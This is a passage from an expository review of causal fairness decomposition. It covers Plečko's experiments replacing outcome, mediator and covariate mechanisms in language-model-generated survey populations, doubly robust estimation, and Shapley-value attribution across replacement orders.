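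The paper's account of the other two pathways is unreliable. It reports negative indirect and spurious effects and concludes that both made Black patients more likely to receive acute care. But its definitions measure these two effects in the reverse direction, so negative values mean that both made Black patients less likely to receive it. The paper's interpretation of the sign is correct in a third application, on the earnings of US government employees, where a negative indirect effect favours men, the x1 group.

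*An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same database, suggests a reason for the direct effect. It analysed actual deaths among 38,844 patients, without a prediction model. Mortality was 0.8 points higher among White patients than among Black patients, with a direct effect of +1.0 points, an indirect effect of −1.3 and a spurious effect of +1.1. A comparison of Indigenous and non-Indigenous people among more than a million patients in Australia found effects with the same signs, including a direct effect of +0.5 points.

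Plečko and colleagues suspect that minority patients survive more often than otherwise similar patients because of differences in access to primary care, and they doubt that the reason is biological. People with poor access may end up in intensive care for conditions that a family doctor could have treated earlier, so the minority patients who arrive there would be less severely ill on average. Australian admission rates fit this explanation, since Indigenous people were 182 percent more likely than others to enter intensive care for a medical reason but 14 percent less likely to do so after elective surgery. Plečko and colleagues could not run the same check for Boston because the data cover a single hospital.

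If they are right, the direct effect reflects who reaches intensive care and could exist even if the groups were treated the same there. An optimal score would reproduce this effect, and the outcome step would show only what the cutoff added to it.

The later study also counts chronic health as a mediator, whereas *Mind the Gap* counts it as a covariate. Moving a variable between the two roles can shift part of the group gap from the indirect effect to the spurious effect, or the reverse. The direct effect stays the same because its formula averages over the joint distribution of covariates and mediators in group x0.

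### Testing the score and the cutoff separately

A change in the outcome mechanism can come from the associations a model learned, from errors in estimating them, or from the rule that turns scores into decisions. Each cause has a different remedy, and the size of the outcome step does not show which remedy is needed.

The decision rule is the easiest to test, because an analyst can hold the scores fixed and move the cutoff. *Implementing Causal Perception* (2026) does this when comparing two causal models of the same situation, one of which has no direct arrow from gender to the outcome. It computes the causal gap between women and men at every cutoff from 0 to 1. The contrast between the two models was similar throughout, so it did not depend on picking a particular cutoff.

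Before applying any cutoff, the analyst can test the score by comparing the effects on it with the effects on the real outcome. A difference may reflect how the developers trained the model as much as what was in the data. *Bias Amplification in Image Classification* used an image classification task with artificial biases of controlled strength. Bias amplification was correlated with the model's accuracy, its capacity and the amount of training data, and it varied greatly during training. Retraining with more data or a different model size is therefore a useful check. If the difference shrinks as the data grow, estimation error is the more likely cause.

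A harder problem is that nobody knows the optimal score, so an analyst has to estimate it from the same kind of data that the developers used, and that estimate also has errors. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* separates the fairness of the data, which depends on the true probabilities, from the fairness of a fitted model. For decisions with a cutoff, the estimates and confidence intervals for data fairness and model fairness are identical if they use the same fitted rule and sample. An analyst therefore needs a second, preferably better, estimate of the true rates to separate a model's errors from the real pattern.

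### Later applications

In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2025), Plečko and Bareinboim try to prevent amplification during training. They train predictors with chosen pathways removed, and on each remaining pathway they require the effect on the prediction to equal the effect on the real outcome. They found that removing pathways almost always reduced accuracy. If the prediction is a probability, a cutoff applied afterwards could still make the two effects differ, as in the example with degrees.

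Other researchers have used the three pathways to analyze scores or outcomes separately. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) studies the effect of race on a recidivism score, with methods that give a range for each effect when the data cannot determine a single value. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026) follows patients in Australia and New Zealand after admission to intensive care, and finds that the indirect effect of Indigenous status on survival declines over time while the spurious effect grows for the first 180 days.

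The 2026 method for generative models extends *Mind the Gap* by adding the mediator and covariate steps. However, it treats the outcome mechanism as a single unit, without separating the score from the cutoff.

For a language model, the closest thing to a cutoff is the way it selects its answers. Suppose a model gives a 20 percent probability that a certain kind of person smokes marijuana. If it samples its answers at random, about a fifth of such characters will smoke, as in the hiring lottery, but if it always gives the likelier answer, none will. Plečko sampled at random from the models' unaltered probabilities, so the experiments add no such cutoff. However, a model that has learned to give the typical answer nearly every time would produce much the same result as one with a cutoff.

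## Experiments that swap mechanisms in language models

Replacing all three mechanisms requires a model that can generate a person's full record, and Plečko's 2026 experiments appear to be the only ones so far that replace all three one at a time. They pair ten language models with three US surveys from 2023. For each of the 30 pairs, Plečko estimates the direct, indirect and spurious effects at stages 1, 2 and 3 and compares them with the effects in the survey.

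### Models, surveys and baselines

The ten models belong to six families, and anyone can download their weights. They are Meta's Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 (9 and 27 billion), Google's Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion), DeepSeek's models (7 and 32 billion), Mistral's Ministral 3 (8 billion) and Microsoft's Phi-4.

The marijuana study uses the National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH), and the diabetes study uses the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS), a telephone survey. A third study examines sex and pay among employed adults in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey (ACS). In that study, x0 stands for men and x1 for women, and the outcome is earning less than $50,000 a year. The covariates are age, race and region, and the mediators are education, hours worked and type of employer.

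Plečko drew 8,192 people from each survey, using the survey weights to make each sample resemble the national population. Every model received the same people, so differences between models at stages 1 and 2 do not come from different samples. The table shows the real-world effects in percentage points, with 95 percent margins.

| Survey and outcome | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
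| NSDUH, monthly marijuana use | −3.8 ± 1.8 | +0.2 ± 0.7 | +1.8 ± 1.0 |
| BRFSS, diabetes | +5.7 ± 2.0 | +2.7 ± 1.3 | −5.2 ± 1.3 |
| ACS, earning under $50,000 | +10.4 ± 1.9 | +0.3 ± 1.3 | +0.5 ± 2.7 |

The pay gap is almost entirely direct. Women were about 10 percentage points more likely to earn under $50,000 than men of the same age, race and region who had the same education, hours and type of employer. The indirect effect is close to zero, but the analysis treats the mediators as one block, so two opposite influences could cancel out, for example if women had more education but worked shorter hours.

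Three of the nine baselines are statistically indistinguishable from zero: the indirect effect on marijuana use, and the indirect and spurious effects on pay. If a model's effect has the opposite sign to one of these baselines, the model may therefore not have reversed a real effect.

### From a prompt to a row of data

Plečko's prompt tells the model that it is a data generator and describes the population, such as adults living in the United States in 2023. It asks for a single story of under 200 words, then lists the "known facts to be mentioned" with their values, such as "race = White", and the "unknown facts to be mentioned" with the values the model may choose from, such as seven income brackets.

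At each new stage, lines move from the first list to the second, the list of unknown facts. In the marijuana study, education and income move at stage 2, and race, age and sex move at stage 3.

In one example, the character has a "Bachelor's or higher degree", which is almost exactly the menu's wording and therefore easy to code.

The prompt specifies one person at a time and includes no instruction to make the stories match national frequencies overall. A model that always described the most typical person would be following the prompt, but its characters could show group gaps very different from the survey's. Plečko calls the frequencies in these stories the model's beliefs, although they describe only its output.

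A second model, Llama 3.3 70B, then turns each story into data by answering a separate multiple-choice question about each unknown fact. Plečko records the option the model gives the highest probability. This step involves no sampling, so all the randomness comes from the model that wrote the story.

To check the annotator, a person coded 140 randomly chosen story-variable pairs from stage 3 of the marijuana study, spread evenly over the ten models. In 4.9 percent of cases, the story left the fact out or was too vague to code. The annotator agreed with the person in 96.4 percent of the remaining cases, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

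Errors at this rate could not reverse a large gap if they were equally common in both groups and in both directions. A 10-point gap would appear as about 9.3 points. Errors concentrated in one group would distort the gap more, and 140 cases are too few to compare error rates by race. Errors also accumulate over the stages, because the annotator reads one fact per story at stage 1 and six at stage 3, including the character's race. If each reading is independently right 96.4 percent of the time, about one in five stage 3 stories contains at least one wrong value.

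The later experiments by Okanović and colleagues suggest that a good annotator adds very little error. Their annotator, Qwen3.8 27B, can answer that a fact is not available, an option that Plečko's annotation prompt did not include. In one part of the study, they drew all the characters' attributes from survey data, and the language models only wrote stories around them. The annotator recovered between 98.7 and nearly 100 percent of the values, depending on which model wrote the story. The group gaps in the final outcomes were within 0.7 points of the real ones on average. The errors were much larger when the models chose the values themselves, and these errors are therefore unlikely to come from writing or coding the stories.

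### Estimating the effects

Each stage produces a table of people, which the analyst uses to find the four averages A to D. A and D are observed rates, but B and C must be estimated. B, for example, is the rate of marijuana use White people would have if they kept their age, sex, education and income but f_Y were applied to them as if they were minority people.

The simplest approach is to fit a regression that predicts marijuana use among minority people, apply it to every White person and average the predictions. But any error in the regression then passes straight into the estimate. Plečko's estimator corrects for this with the actual outcomes of minority people:

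B = (1/n₀) × [Σ over White people of μ(z, w) + Σ over minority people of r(z, w) × (y − μ(z, w))]

Here n₀ is the number of White people, μ(z, w) is the predicted rate for minority people with characteristics z and w, and y is a minority person's actual outcome (1 or 0). The weight r(z, w) is the number of White people per minority person among people with those characteristics.

Suppose 90 White and 30 minority people share the same age, sex, education and income. The regression predicts that 20 percent of the minority people smoke marijuana, but 9 of the 30 actually do. Applying the predicted rate to the White people gives 90 × 0.2 = 18 users. The regression predicted 6 users among the minority people, which is 3 too few. Each of these 3 counts three times because there are three White people per minority person, so the correction adds 3 × 3 = 9 users. The corrected total is 18 + 9 = 27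 users out of 90, or 30 percent, which is the true minority rate.

Statisticians call this kind of estimator doubly robust because it approaches the right answer in large samples if at least one of the regression and the weights is right. Plečko fits both with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, and uses cross-fitting, so that each person's prediction comes from a model fitted to other people.

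The correction becomes unstable when the groups barely overlap. If 90 White people and only one minority person shared the same characteristics, the minority person's answer would count 90 times. Okanović and colleagues use the same type of estimator and report an average error of 1,076 percentage points for Gemma 4 31B in one condition, which is impossible for a difference between two probabilities. They attribute the error to weak overlap in NSDUH, which made the estimate unstable.

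Plečko's margins of error reflect chance in which people and stories were sampled, but not annotator mistakes, different prompt wording or errors in the causal diagram. Each step's margin is the square root of the sum of the squared margins at the two stages it compares, which is the formula for independent samples. But stages 0, 1 and 2 use the same survey respondents, so the true margins for the first two steps may be narrower.

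### Gemma 3 27B and marijuana use

Plečko titled the first of two case studies "Gemma 3 27B Thinks Minorities Use More Marijuana". The table gives the size of each effect, in percentage points, at each stage from the survey to the fully generated population.

| Effect | Survey | Outcome step | Mediator step | Covariate step | Gemma, stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −3.8 ± 1.8 | +2.0 ± 3.3 | +6.1 ± 4.0 | −5.3 ± 8.8 | −1.0 ± 8.3 |
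| Indirect | +0.2 ± 0.7 | −1.3 ± 1.4 | +0.7 ± 2.2 | +1.4 ± 5.2 | +1.0 ± 4.9 |
| Spurious | +1.8 ± 1.0 | +1.9 ± 3.2 | +2.9 ± 4.4 | −0.9 ± 9.5 | +5.8 ± 8.9 |

The heading is based on the direct effect at stage 2. In the survey, minority adults are less likely to smoke marijuana than otherwise similar White adults. When Gemma supplies only marijuana use, the direct effect is −1.8 ± 2.7 points. At stage 2, when Gemma also supplies education and income, the effect becomes +4.3 ± 2.9 points, a statistically significant reversal. At stage 3, when Gemma supplies everything, the estimate is negative again.

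Of the nine steps in the table, only the mediator step for the direct effect is distinguishable from zero. The outcome and mediator steps for the spurious effect are too uncertain individually, but together they raise that effect by 4.9 points, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points.

The stage 3 interval runs from about −9 to +7 points, which includes both the survey's effect and Gemma's effect at stage 2, so the result doesn't show whether the reversal persists. Weak overlap is a likely reason the interval is so wide. If Gemma made most of its characters White, or gave the two groups very different ages and incomes, a few minority characters would carry most of the weight in the estimate.

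The stage 1 result also limits what the heading can mean, because Gemma, when given real people's education and income, did not portray minority people as significantly more likely to smoke marijuana than similar White people. Plečko warns that the stereotype could affect tasks such as risk scoring. But a risk-scoring system would usually receive education and income, as Gemma did at stage 1, where the reversal did not appear. The evidence for this danger is stronger for requests that give only race, age and sex and leave the model to fill in the rest.

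A mediator step can change a direct effect only through an interaction, so the effect of race on marijuana use in Gemma's stories presumably varies with education or income. Gemma's White characters would then more often have the education or income levels at which being a minority raises marijuana use. Alternatively, Gemma's rule for marijuana use may itself change when the prompt doesn't specify education and income.

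The total gap, which is the sum of the three effects, is −1.8 points in the survey, about +1 at stage 1, +10.6 at stage 2 and +5.8 at stage 3. Most of the change therefore comes at the mediator step, even though the indirect effect, which runs through education and income, hardly changes at any stage.

### Qwen 3.5 27B and diabetes

The other case study concerns the reversed diabetes gap in Qwen's stories. The outcome step accounts for most of the change in the direct effect, lowering the effect by 5.6 points (margin 2.9), from +5.7 to +0.2 ± 2.1. Given a real person's age, sex, education, income, body mass index and exercise, Qwen makes diabetes about equally likely for minority and White people.

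The remaining two steps together change the direct effect from +0.2 to −1.8 ± 1.6. Plečko describes the final value as a significant reversal, though it is only just distinguishable from zero. The 2-point change has a margin of about 2.6, so it could be due to chance. The evidence that Qwen's stories lack the real direct effect is much stronger than the evidence that they contain an opposite one.

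The changes in the other two effects are as follows.

| Effect | Survey | Outcome step | Mediator step | Covariate step | Qwen, stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | +2.7 ± 1.3 | +0.5 ± 1.8 | −3.3 ± 2.2 | −6.2 ± 2.4 | −6.3 ± 1.5 |
| Spurious | −5.2 ± 1.3 | +3.4 ± 1.8 | −3.1 ± 2.7 | +3.2 ± 4.1 | −1.6 ± 3.3 |

The indirect effect is nearly the same at stage 1 as in the survey, so Qwen links education, income, weight and exercise to diabetes strongly enough to reproduce it. The effect disappears at the mediator step, where the differences between minority and White characters in Qwen's own mediators no longer produce a difference in diabetes. The covariate step then makes the effect strongly negative. The changes at both the mediator and covariate steps are distinguishable from zero.

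Surprisingly, the largest step here comes from replacing the covariate mechanism. Plečko attributes it to Qwen's beliefs about characteristics correlated with race. A change in the characters' ages and sexes could have this result only if the indirect effect in Qwen's stories varied a great deal with age or sex, and Qwen's White characters were concentrated where it is most negative. The step might also include changes that the different prompt caused in the other mechanisms.

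The spurious effect shrinks from −5.2 to −1.8 at stage 1, even though everybody still has their real age. The younger age of minority adults thus protects them less under Qwen's outcome mechanism. At stage 2 the effect returns to −4.8, presumably because older characters receive incomes, weights or exercise habits that raise their risk. The changes at the outcome and mediator steps are distinguishable from zero, but the change at the covariate step is not.

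Plečko concludes that the fully generated stories no longer contain the age advantage of minority adults. The final estimate of −1.6 ± 3.3 is compatible with no advantage, but also with one nearly as large as in the survey. The overall change is 3.6 points, with a margin of about 3.5.

The total gap reverses only when Qwen invents the characters' circumstances as well as their diagnoses. When Qwen supplies only the diabetes diagnosis, minority people still have more diabetes, by about 1.6 points instead of 3.2. Most of the direct effect disappears, which lowers the gap by 5.6 points, but the weaker age advantage raises it by 3.4. When Qwen also invents the circumstances, the gap falls from +1.6 to −9.7 points, mostly because of the indirect effect. An audit that gave Qwen complete patient records would therefore miss most of the reversal.

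Plečko seems to have chosen the two case studies for their striking results, so their margins are less reassuring than they look. Ten models, three surveys and nine steps give 270 step contributions. Even if no replacement changed anything, about 13 of them would appear distinguishable from zero by chance. Gemma's mediator step for the direct effect is about three standard errors from zero, and one such result could well occur by chance among 270 estimates. Qwen's covariate step for the indirect effect is about five standard errors from zero, which chance is very unlikely to explain.

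### Amplified, dampened and reversed effects

To summarize all ten models, Plečko labels each effect at each stage as amplified, dampened or reversed. If a model's effect has the same sign as the real-world effect, the model amplifies the real-world effect when its own is larger and dampens it when its own is smaller. If the signs differ, the model reverses it. Each model receives 27 labels, one for each of three pathways at three stages in three surveys. The table converts Plečko's percentages into counts.

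| Model | Amplified | Dampened | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 4 | 15 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Phi-4 | 6 | 15 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 12 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 8 | 16 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 10 | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 12 | 13 | 2 |
| All models | 90 | 126 | 54 |

The percentages in Plečko's table must cover every effect, although the text describes them as shares of only the effects that put minority adults or women at a disadvantage. Seven of the nine baselines are disadvantages, which would give 21 labels per model, but the published percentages include 15 and 44, and no multiple of 1/21 rounds to either. All the percentages are rounded multiples of 1/27, which matches the 27 labels that all nine baselines would give.

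The labels therefore give little information about which group a model favours. For example, if a model amplifies the real direct effect on marijuana use, its minority characters smoke even less than similar White characters. If it amplifies the direct effect on pay, women are even more likely to have low earnings.

The labels also don't account for statistical uncertainty. Qwen's indirect effect on diabetes was −0.1 ± 1.8 at stage 2 and −6.3 ± 1.5 at stage 3, and both count as reversals. Of the nine labels for Gemma 3 27B in the marijuana study, four are amplifications, two are dampenings and three are reversals. Only two of the nine effects, the direct and spurious effects at stage 2, differ from the survey's by more than the margin of error.

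There is no label for an unchanged effect, so even a perfect model would receive a mixture of the three labels. Suppose the survey estimates were exactly right and a model reproduced every mechanism perfectly, with the same margins of error as the survey. For the three baselines close to zero, chance would still give the wrong sign about a third of the time, producing roughly three reversals among the model's 27 labels. Four of the ten models had three reversals or fewer, so the table is no evidence of a real reversal in those models. Qwen 3.5 27B had twelve, well beyond what chance would produce.

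The 27 labels also aren't independent evidence, because all three stages include the model's outcome mechanism. If an effect were wrong only because of that mechanism, the error could appear in the table three times.

Plečko's more informative observation is that nearly all the models dampened or reversed the spurious effect on diabetes. In the survey, this effect is −5.2 points with a margin of 1.3, so it is clearly negative. Minority adults' real health advantage from being younger was therefore generally weaker or absent in the models' output. The models showed no common pattern for the direct effect on marijuana use, which is also clearly negative in the survey.

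### Do related models share the same biases?

Models from one developer often share training data and methods. To test whether they also have similar biases, Plečko combined each model's 27 effects into a profile and measured the distance between two profiles by adding up the absolute differences. The closest pair, at 0.35, was Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, which come from different developers. The two Llama models were 0.39 apart, the two Qwen models 0.62 and the two Gemma models 1.22.

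The average distance between models in the same family was 0.80. Plečko shuffled the family labels 5,000 times and got an average of 0.76. The p-value was 0.62, so the test found no evidence that models from the same family are more alike than models from different families.

The test could easily have missed a real resemblance, because only four families contribute a pair. Two of those pairs include a model that is far from most of the others, Gemma 3 4B in one and DeepSeek 7B in the other. DeepSeek-R1 32B is also an awkward member of its family, since DeepSeek built it on a Qwen model. Plečko notes that the test's statistical power cannot be calculated.

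Sampling error also makes the distances hard to interpret. A distance of 0.35 over 27 effects averages 1.3 points per effect, which is smaller than most of the margins in the two case studies, so two models with identical mechanisms could easily be that far apart.

### Newer and larger models

The largest model Plečko tested has 70 billion parameters and dates from 2024, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026. Plečko left out closed models because of cost, since three stages and three surveys require roughly 74,000 stories from each model.

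No independent group appears to have repeated the step-by-step replacement. The closest follow-up is a study by Okanović and colleagues, including Plečko, which uses the same three surveys and includes two newer models, Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The table shows the average absolute difference, in percentage points, between the effects in the models' stories and the real effects when each model chose all the attributes, as at stage 3.

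| Model | Total gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 10.3 | 8.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.1 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 5.1 | 6.5 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.5 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

The newer and larger models did no better than Llama 3 8B on the total gap. For all four models, the direct effect had the largest error of the three pathways, though only barely for Llama. The averages probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are, because a quarter of the weight goes to an artificial population that Okanović and colleagues created with known causal rules, and no model could have learned that population's gaps from its training data.

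The study also measured gaps in some of the mediators, such as low income and obesity, which reflect f_W more directly than a mediator step does. The average errors in these gaps ranged from 6.4 to 12.0 points. The models therefore produce unrealistic group differences in the mediators, whatever effect this has on the final outcome.

Asking the models to reason before writing reduced the error in the total gap from 5.1 to 2.2 points for Qwen3.8 27B but raised it from 4.1 to 8.9 points for Llama 3 8B. A model's implicit mechanisms evidently change with the prompt.

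Okanović and colleagues also ran a version on NSDUH and the artificial population in which the prompt supplied the protected attribute and the covariates, as at stage 2. The average error in the total gap was 9.2 points, and it was still 9.2 when the prompt also gave the correct rate of each requested attribute among people with the supplied characteristics. Lacking the correct rates is therefore only part of the problem, because a model can have a rate in its prompt and still fail to match it over many stories. In one of these runs, all of Gemma 4 31B's characters had the same answer on marijuana use, much as if the model had applied a cutoff to the rate in the prompt.

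Even so, *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) found that models reproduce the rates poorly overall. It tested them on ten US datasets, including the three surveys used here. One question asked whether a person of a given age had ever used marijuana, and the paper compared the probabilities of the model's answers with the survey's figures. The poor results are a reason to expect the models' mechanisms to differ from the real ones.

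Okanović and colleagues used a frontier system, ChatGPT 6 Astra, but only to propose causal diagrams. Evidence on how such systems portray people has to come from research on simulated survey respondents. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) tested eight models, from small open-weight ones to two frontier systems, by having them answer surveys as people with several identity attributes. It found that the models could represent only about one or two dimensions of an identity at once. If that also holds for stories, the influence of race on a character may depend on how many other facts about the character the prompt includes.

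*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) changed individual demographic details of simulated respondents and found that the models' answers changed with every detail. The changes followed human data for a respondent's role and education, but the models also produced demographic effects that the human data did not support. This agrees with Plečko's finding that models can add group differences of their own. Neither study replaced mechanisms one at a time, so neither can show whether such differences in larger models come mainly from the outcome, mediator or covariate mechanisms.

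## How the order of replacement changes the attribution

In the worked example on income and illness, replacing the outcome mechanism and then the mediator mechanism raised the gap from 4 to 10 to 30 percentage points. An analyst could equally well replace the mediator mechanism first. The two groups would then have the model's rates of low income, 20 and 80 percent, but a low income would raise the chance of illness by only 20 points, as it does in reality. The gap would be 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 points. Replacing the outcome mechanism would then raise it to the same 30 points.

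| Order | Gap at each stage | Outcome step | Mediator step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome first | 4, 10, 30 | +6 | +20 |
| Mediator first | 4, 12, 30 | +18 | +8 |

The steps add up to 26 points in both rows, but an analyst would mostly blame the model's incomes after seeing only the first row and its rule for illness after seeing only the second.

Each mechanism contributes 12 points more when the analyst replaces it second than when the analyst replaces it first. Replacing the outcome mechanism alone adds 6 points and replacing the mediator mechanism alone adds 8, but replacing both adds 26, which is 12 more than the sum. These 12 points are an interaction between the two replacements. The model exaggerates the effect of a low income by 0.3 and the difference in low-income rates by 0.4, and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. All 12 points would disappear if the model made only one of these exaggerations,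 so they belong to neither mechanism alone.

The order of replacement matters in this example even though neither rule for illness uses group membership. Its effect therefore does not come from the interaction between group membership and income that allows a mediator step to change the direct effect.

Three mechanisms can be replaced in six different orders. Plečko replaces the outcome mechanism first, while the other two are still real, so the outcome step contains no interactions. The mediator step includes the mediators' interaction with the outcome mechanism, and the covariate step includes every interaction that involves the covariates. Gemma's large mediator step for the direct effect on marijuana use may therefore depend a good deal on Gemma's outcome mechanism. If the mediators were replaced first, the two steps would still add up to 8.1 points, but the split between them might be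 very different.

### Why the language-model studies replace the outcome first

Plečko's order needs only survey records and the model's answers. Any other order requires the analyst to estimate a real-world mechanism from the survey, which Plečko warns may be difficult with limited data and several mediators. In the marijuana study, six education levels, seven income brackets, two racial groups and two sexes make 168 combinations, so the 8,192 respondents average about 49 per combination before the analyst separates them by age.

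Replacing the mediators first is easier than replacing the covariates first. It requires only the real rate of marijuana use among people with given characteristics, and Plečko already fits a regression for that rate to estimate the survey's own effects. Replacing the covariates first also requires the real joint distribution of the mediators, which in the diabetes study are education, income, body mass index and exercise.

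### The same choice in wage decompositions

Labour economists have faced this problem since the 1970s. Suppose men average 10 years of experience and women 6, everyone starts at $10 an hour, and each year of experience adds $2 to a man's hourly pay but only $1 to a woman's. Men then average $30 an hour and women $16. The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition divides the $14 gap into a part explained by experience and an unexplained part. Men's 4 extra years explain $8 of the gap if each year is valued at the men's $2, but only $4 if it is valued at the women's $1, so the unexplained part is $6 in the first case and $10 in the second.

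Ao (2025), in *Gender Wage Gap Analysis Using US Current Population Survey Data*, describes this dependence on the reference group as a problem with the method. Choosing the reference group is the same as choosing the order of replacement. An analyst who starts from women's pay values men's extra years of experience at women's rates if experience is replaced first, and at men's rates if the rates are replaced first.

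Sometimes the research question determines which group's rates to use as the reference. If women would receive men's rates without discrimination, men's rates are the natural choice. Economists can also use a three-part decomposition, which reports the interaction separately. In this example, the interaction would be the 4 extra years times the $1 difference in rates, or $4.

### Averaging over every order

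Budhathoki and colleagues warn that replacing mechanisms in a single order is "in danger of becoming arbitrary". Their remedy is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a payoff among cooperating players. The players here are the mechanisms. The payoff v(T) is the change in the gap when the mechanisms in the set T come from the model and all the others come from the real world. A mechanism's Shapley value is its average step over all possible orders:

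φ_j = Σ over T of [|T|! × (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T)]

The sum covers every set T of mechanisms that excludes mechanism j, where |T| is the number of mechanisms in T and n is the total number of mechanisms. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the mechanisms in T come before j. With two mechanisms, each fraction is one half, so the outcome mechanism gets (6 + 18) / 2 = 12 points and the mediator mechanism gets (20 + 8) / 2 = 14. With three, the outcome mechanism comes first in a third of the orders, so Plečko's outcome step would have a weight of only one third in that mechanism's attribution.

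Dividing each interaction equally among the mechanisms involved gives the same answer. In the example, each mechanism keeps the 6 or 8 points it adds alone and receives half of the 12-point interaction. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) proves that a climate-modelling method that shares interactions this way gives the Shapley value for any number of factors.

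*Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing, 2022) derives a formula for linear rules that resembles a wage decomposition with averaged rates of pay. An input's contribution is the change in its value times the average of its old and new coefficients. In the illness example, the difference in low-income rates grows by 0.4 and the average effect of a low income is 0.35, which again gives 14 points.

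The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the contributions add up to the whole change.
- **Null player:** a mechanism whose replacement never changes anything gets zero.
- **Additivity:** contributions to a sum are the sums of the contributions. A mechanism's contributions to the direct, indirect and spurious effects therefore add up to its contribution to the total gap.
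- **Symmetry:** two mechanisms get equal credit if replacing either one always has the same effect, whichever of the others the analyst has already replaced.

A single fixed order already satisfies the first three, so the reason to average is symmetry. For example, the groups might in reality have equal incomes, and income might have no effect on illness, while the model is the same as before. Replacing either mechanism alone would then leave the gap at zero, and replacing both would raise it to 30 points. A fixed order would attribute all 30 points to the mechanism replaced last, while the Shapley value would attribute 15 to each.

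The method has spread beyond causal fairness. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) proposes using it for bank forecasts, where analysts usually explain a revised forecast by updating one input at a time.

### Estimating the missing combinations

Averaging over every order of replacing the three mechanisms requires the gap for all eight combinations of real and model mechanisms, and Plečko's stages give only four. The mediator-first stage of the illness example illustrates two ways to estimate the other four.

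The first is regression. In the survey, 30 percent of people with low incomes are ill, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. Applying these rates to the model's characters gives an illness rate of 26 percent in group x1, where 80 percent have low incomes, and 14 percent in group x0, where 20 percent do, so the gap is 12 points.

The second is reweighting, which keeps the survey's respondents and their real illnesses but changes how much each person counts. In group x1, 60 percent of respondents have low incomes, compared with 80 percent under the model. Each low-income respondent therefore counts as 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33 people, and each other respondent counts as 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. The weighted illness rate is again 26 percent.

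Quintas-Martinez and colleagues combine the two methods in what they call a multiply robust estimator. It extends the doubly robust correction in Plečko's work to a chain of mechanisms. At each link, either the regression or the weights must be correct, but which one is correct can vary between links. When they left necessary terms out of either the regressions or the weights in simulations, the combined estimator did as well as the component that was still correct. When both were wrong, its errors in the Shapley values were significantly larger than with correct models.

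Reweighting could probably supply the missing combinations for a language model without any new stories. At stage 1 of the marijuana study, for example, people have their real education and income but the model's answer on marijuana. Weighting these people to match the ages and sexes of the model's own characters in each racial group would combine the model's covariate and outcome mechanisms with the real mediator mechanism. Weak overlap between the model's characters and the survey's respondents would again make the weights unstable.

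The number of combinations also doubles with each additional mechanism. An analyst who gave each of the six attributes in the marijuana study its own switch would need 64 combinations.

### Simulations and two studies of pay

Budhathoki and colleagues tested their method on artificial systems in which the target is the sum of up to four inputs and some noise. They shifted the averages of randomly chosen variables and checked whether the method recovered the shifts. With linear regression, the estimates were close to the truth. With boosted trees, which are more flexible, the errors grew with the size of the shifts. But in an additive system, each shift adds the same amount whatever else has changed, so every order gives the same answer. The simulations therefore test how well the method estimates mechanisms, but not whether averaging over orders is useful.

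The main application is the income difference between men and women. The data are 30,718 records from a 1994 US census dataset, and the outcome is earning more than $50,000 a year. In the causal diagram, education affects occupation, and both affect income. The difference came mainly from the mechanism for occupation given education, meaning that men and women with the same education work in different occupations. Education and the income mechanism contributed almost nothing.

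Before attribution, the procedure tests whether each mechanism differs between the two populations, because chance differences between samples would otherwise be counted as contributions. If the test finds no difference, the paper suggests fitting a single rule to the combined data or setting the contribution to zero. The results could therefore omit a real difference that the test missed.

Quintas-Martinez and colleagues repeated the analysis with the same causal diagram and Shapley values but reached a very different conclusion. Their data cover 18,137 men and 14,382 women in the 2015 Current Population Survey. The women earned $7.91 an hour less than the men, a gap of 24 percent. Women's education slightly reduced the gap, and their occupations increased it by slightly more. Most of the gap came from the wage mechanism, meaning differences in pay between men and women with the same education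 and occupation. Among managers with college degrees, for instance, women earned $13.77 an hour less than men. The wage mechanism also includes the effects of anything missing from the data, such as years of work experience.

The order of replacement cannot explain this disagreement, since both studies averaged over all six orders. Their data are two decades apart, and one study examined the chance of earning more than $50,000 a year while the other examined the average hourly wage. Averaging removes the arbitrary choice of order, but other arbitrary choices may affect the attribution as much.

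The causal diagram is another such choice. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses Shapley values to explain why a prediction model performs worse in a new setting. In one of its examples, a model predicts y from x, and its error increases by the same amount whether x causes y and the average of x has shifted, or y causes x and the average of y has shifted. The increase should be attributed to the mechanism for x in the first case and to the mechanism for y in the second. The analyst cannot determine which case applies by averaging over orders.

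### What the average hides

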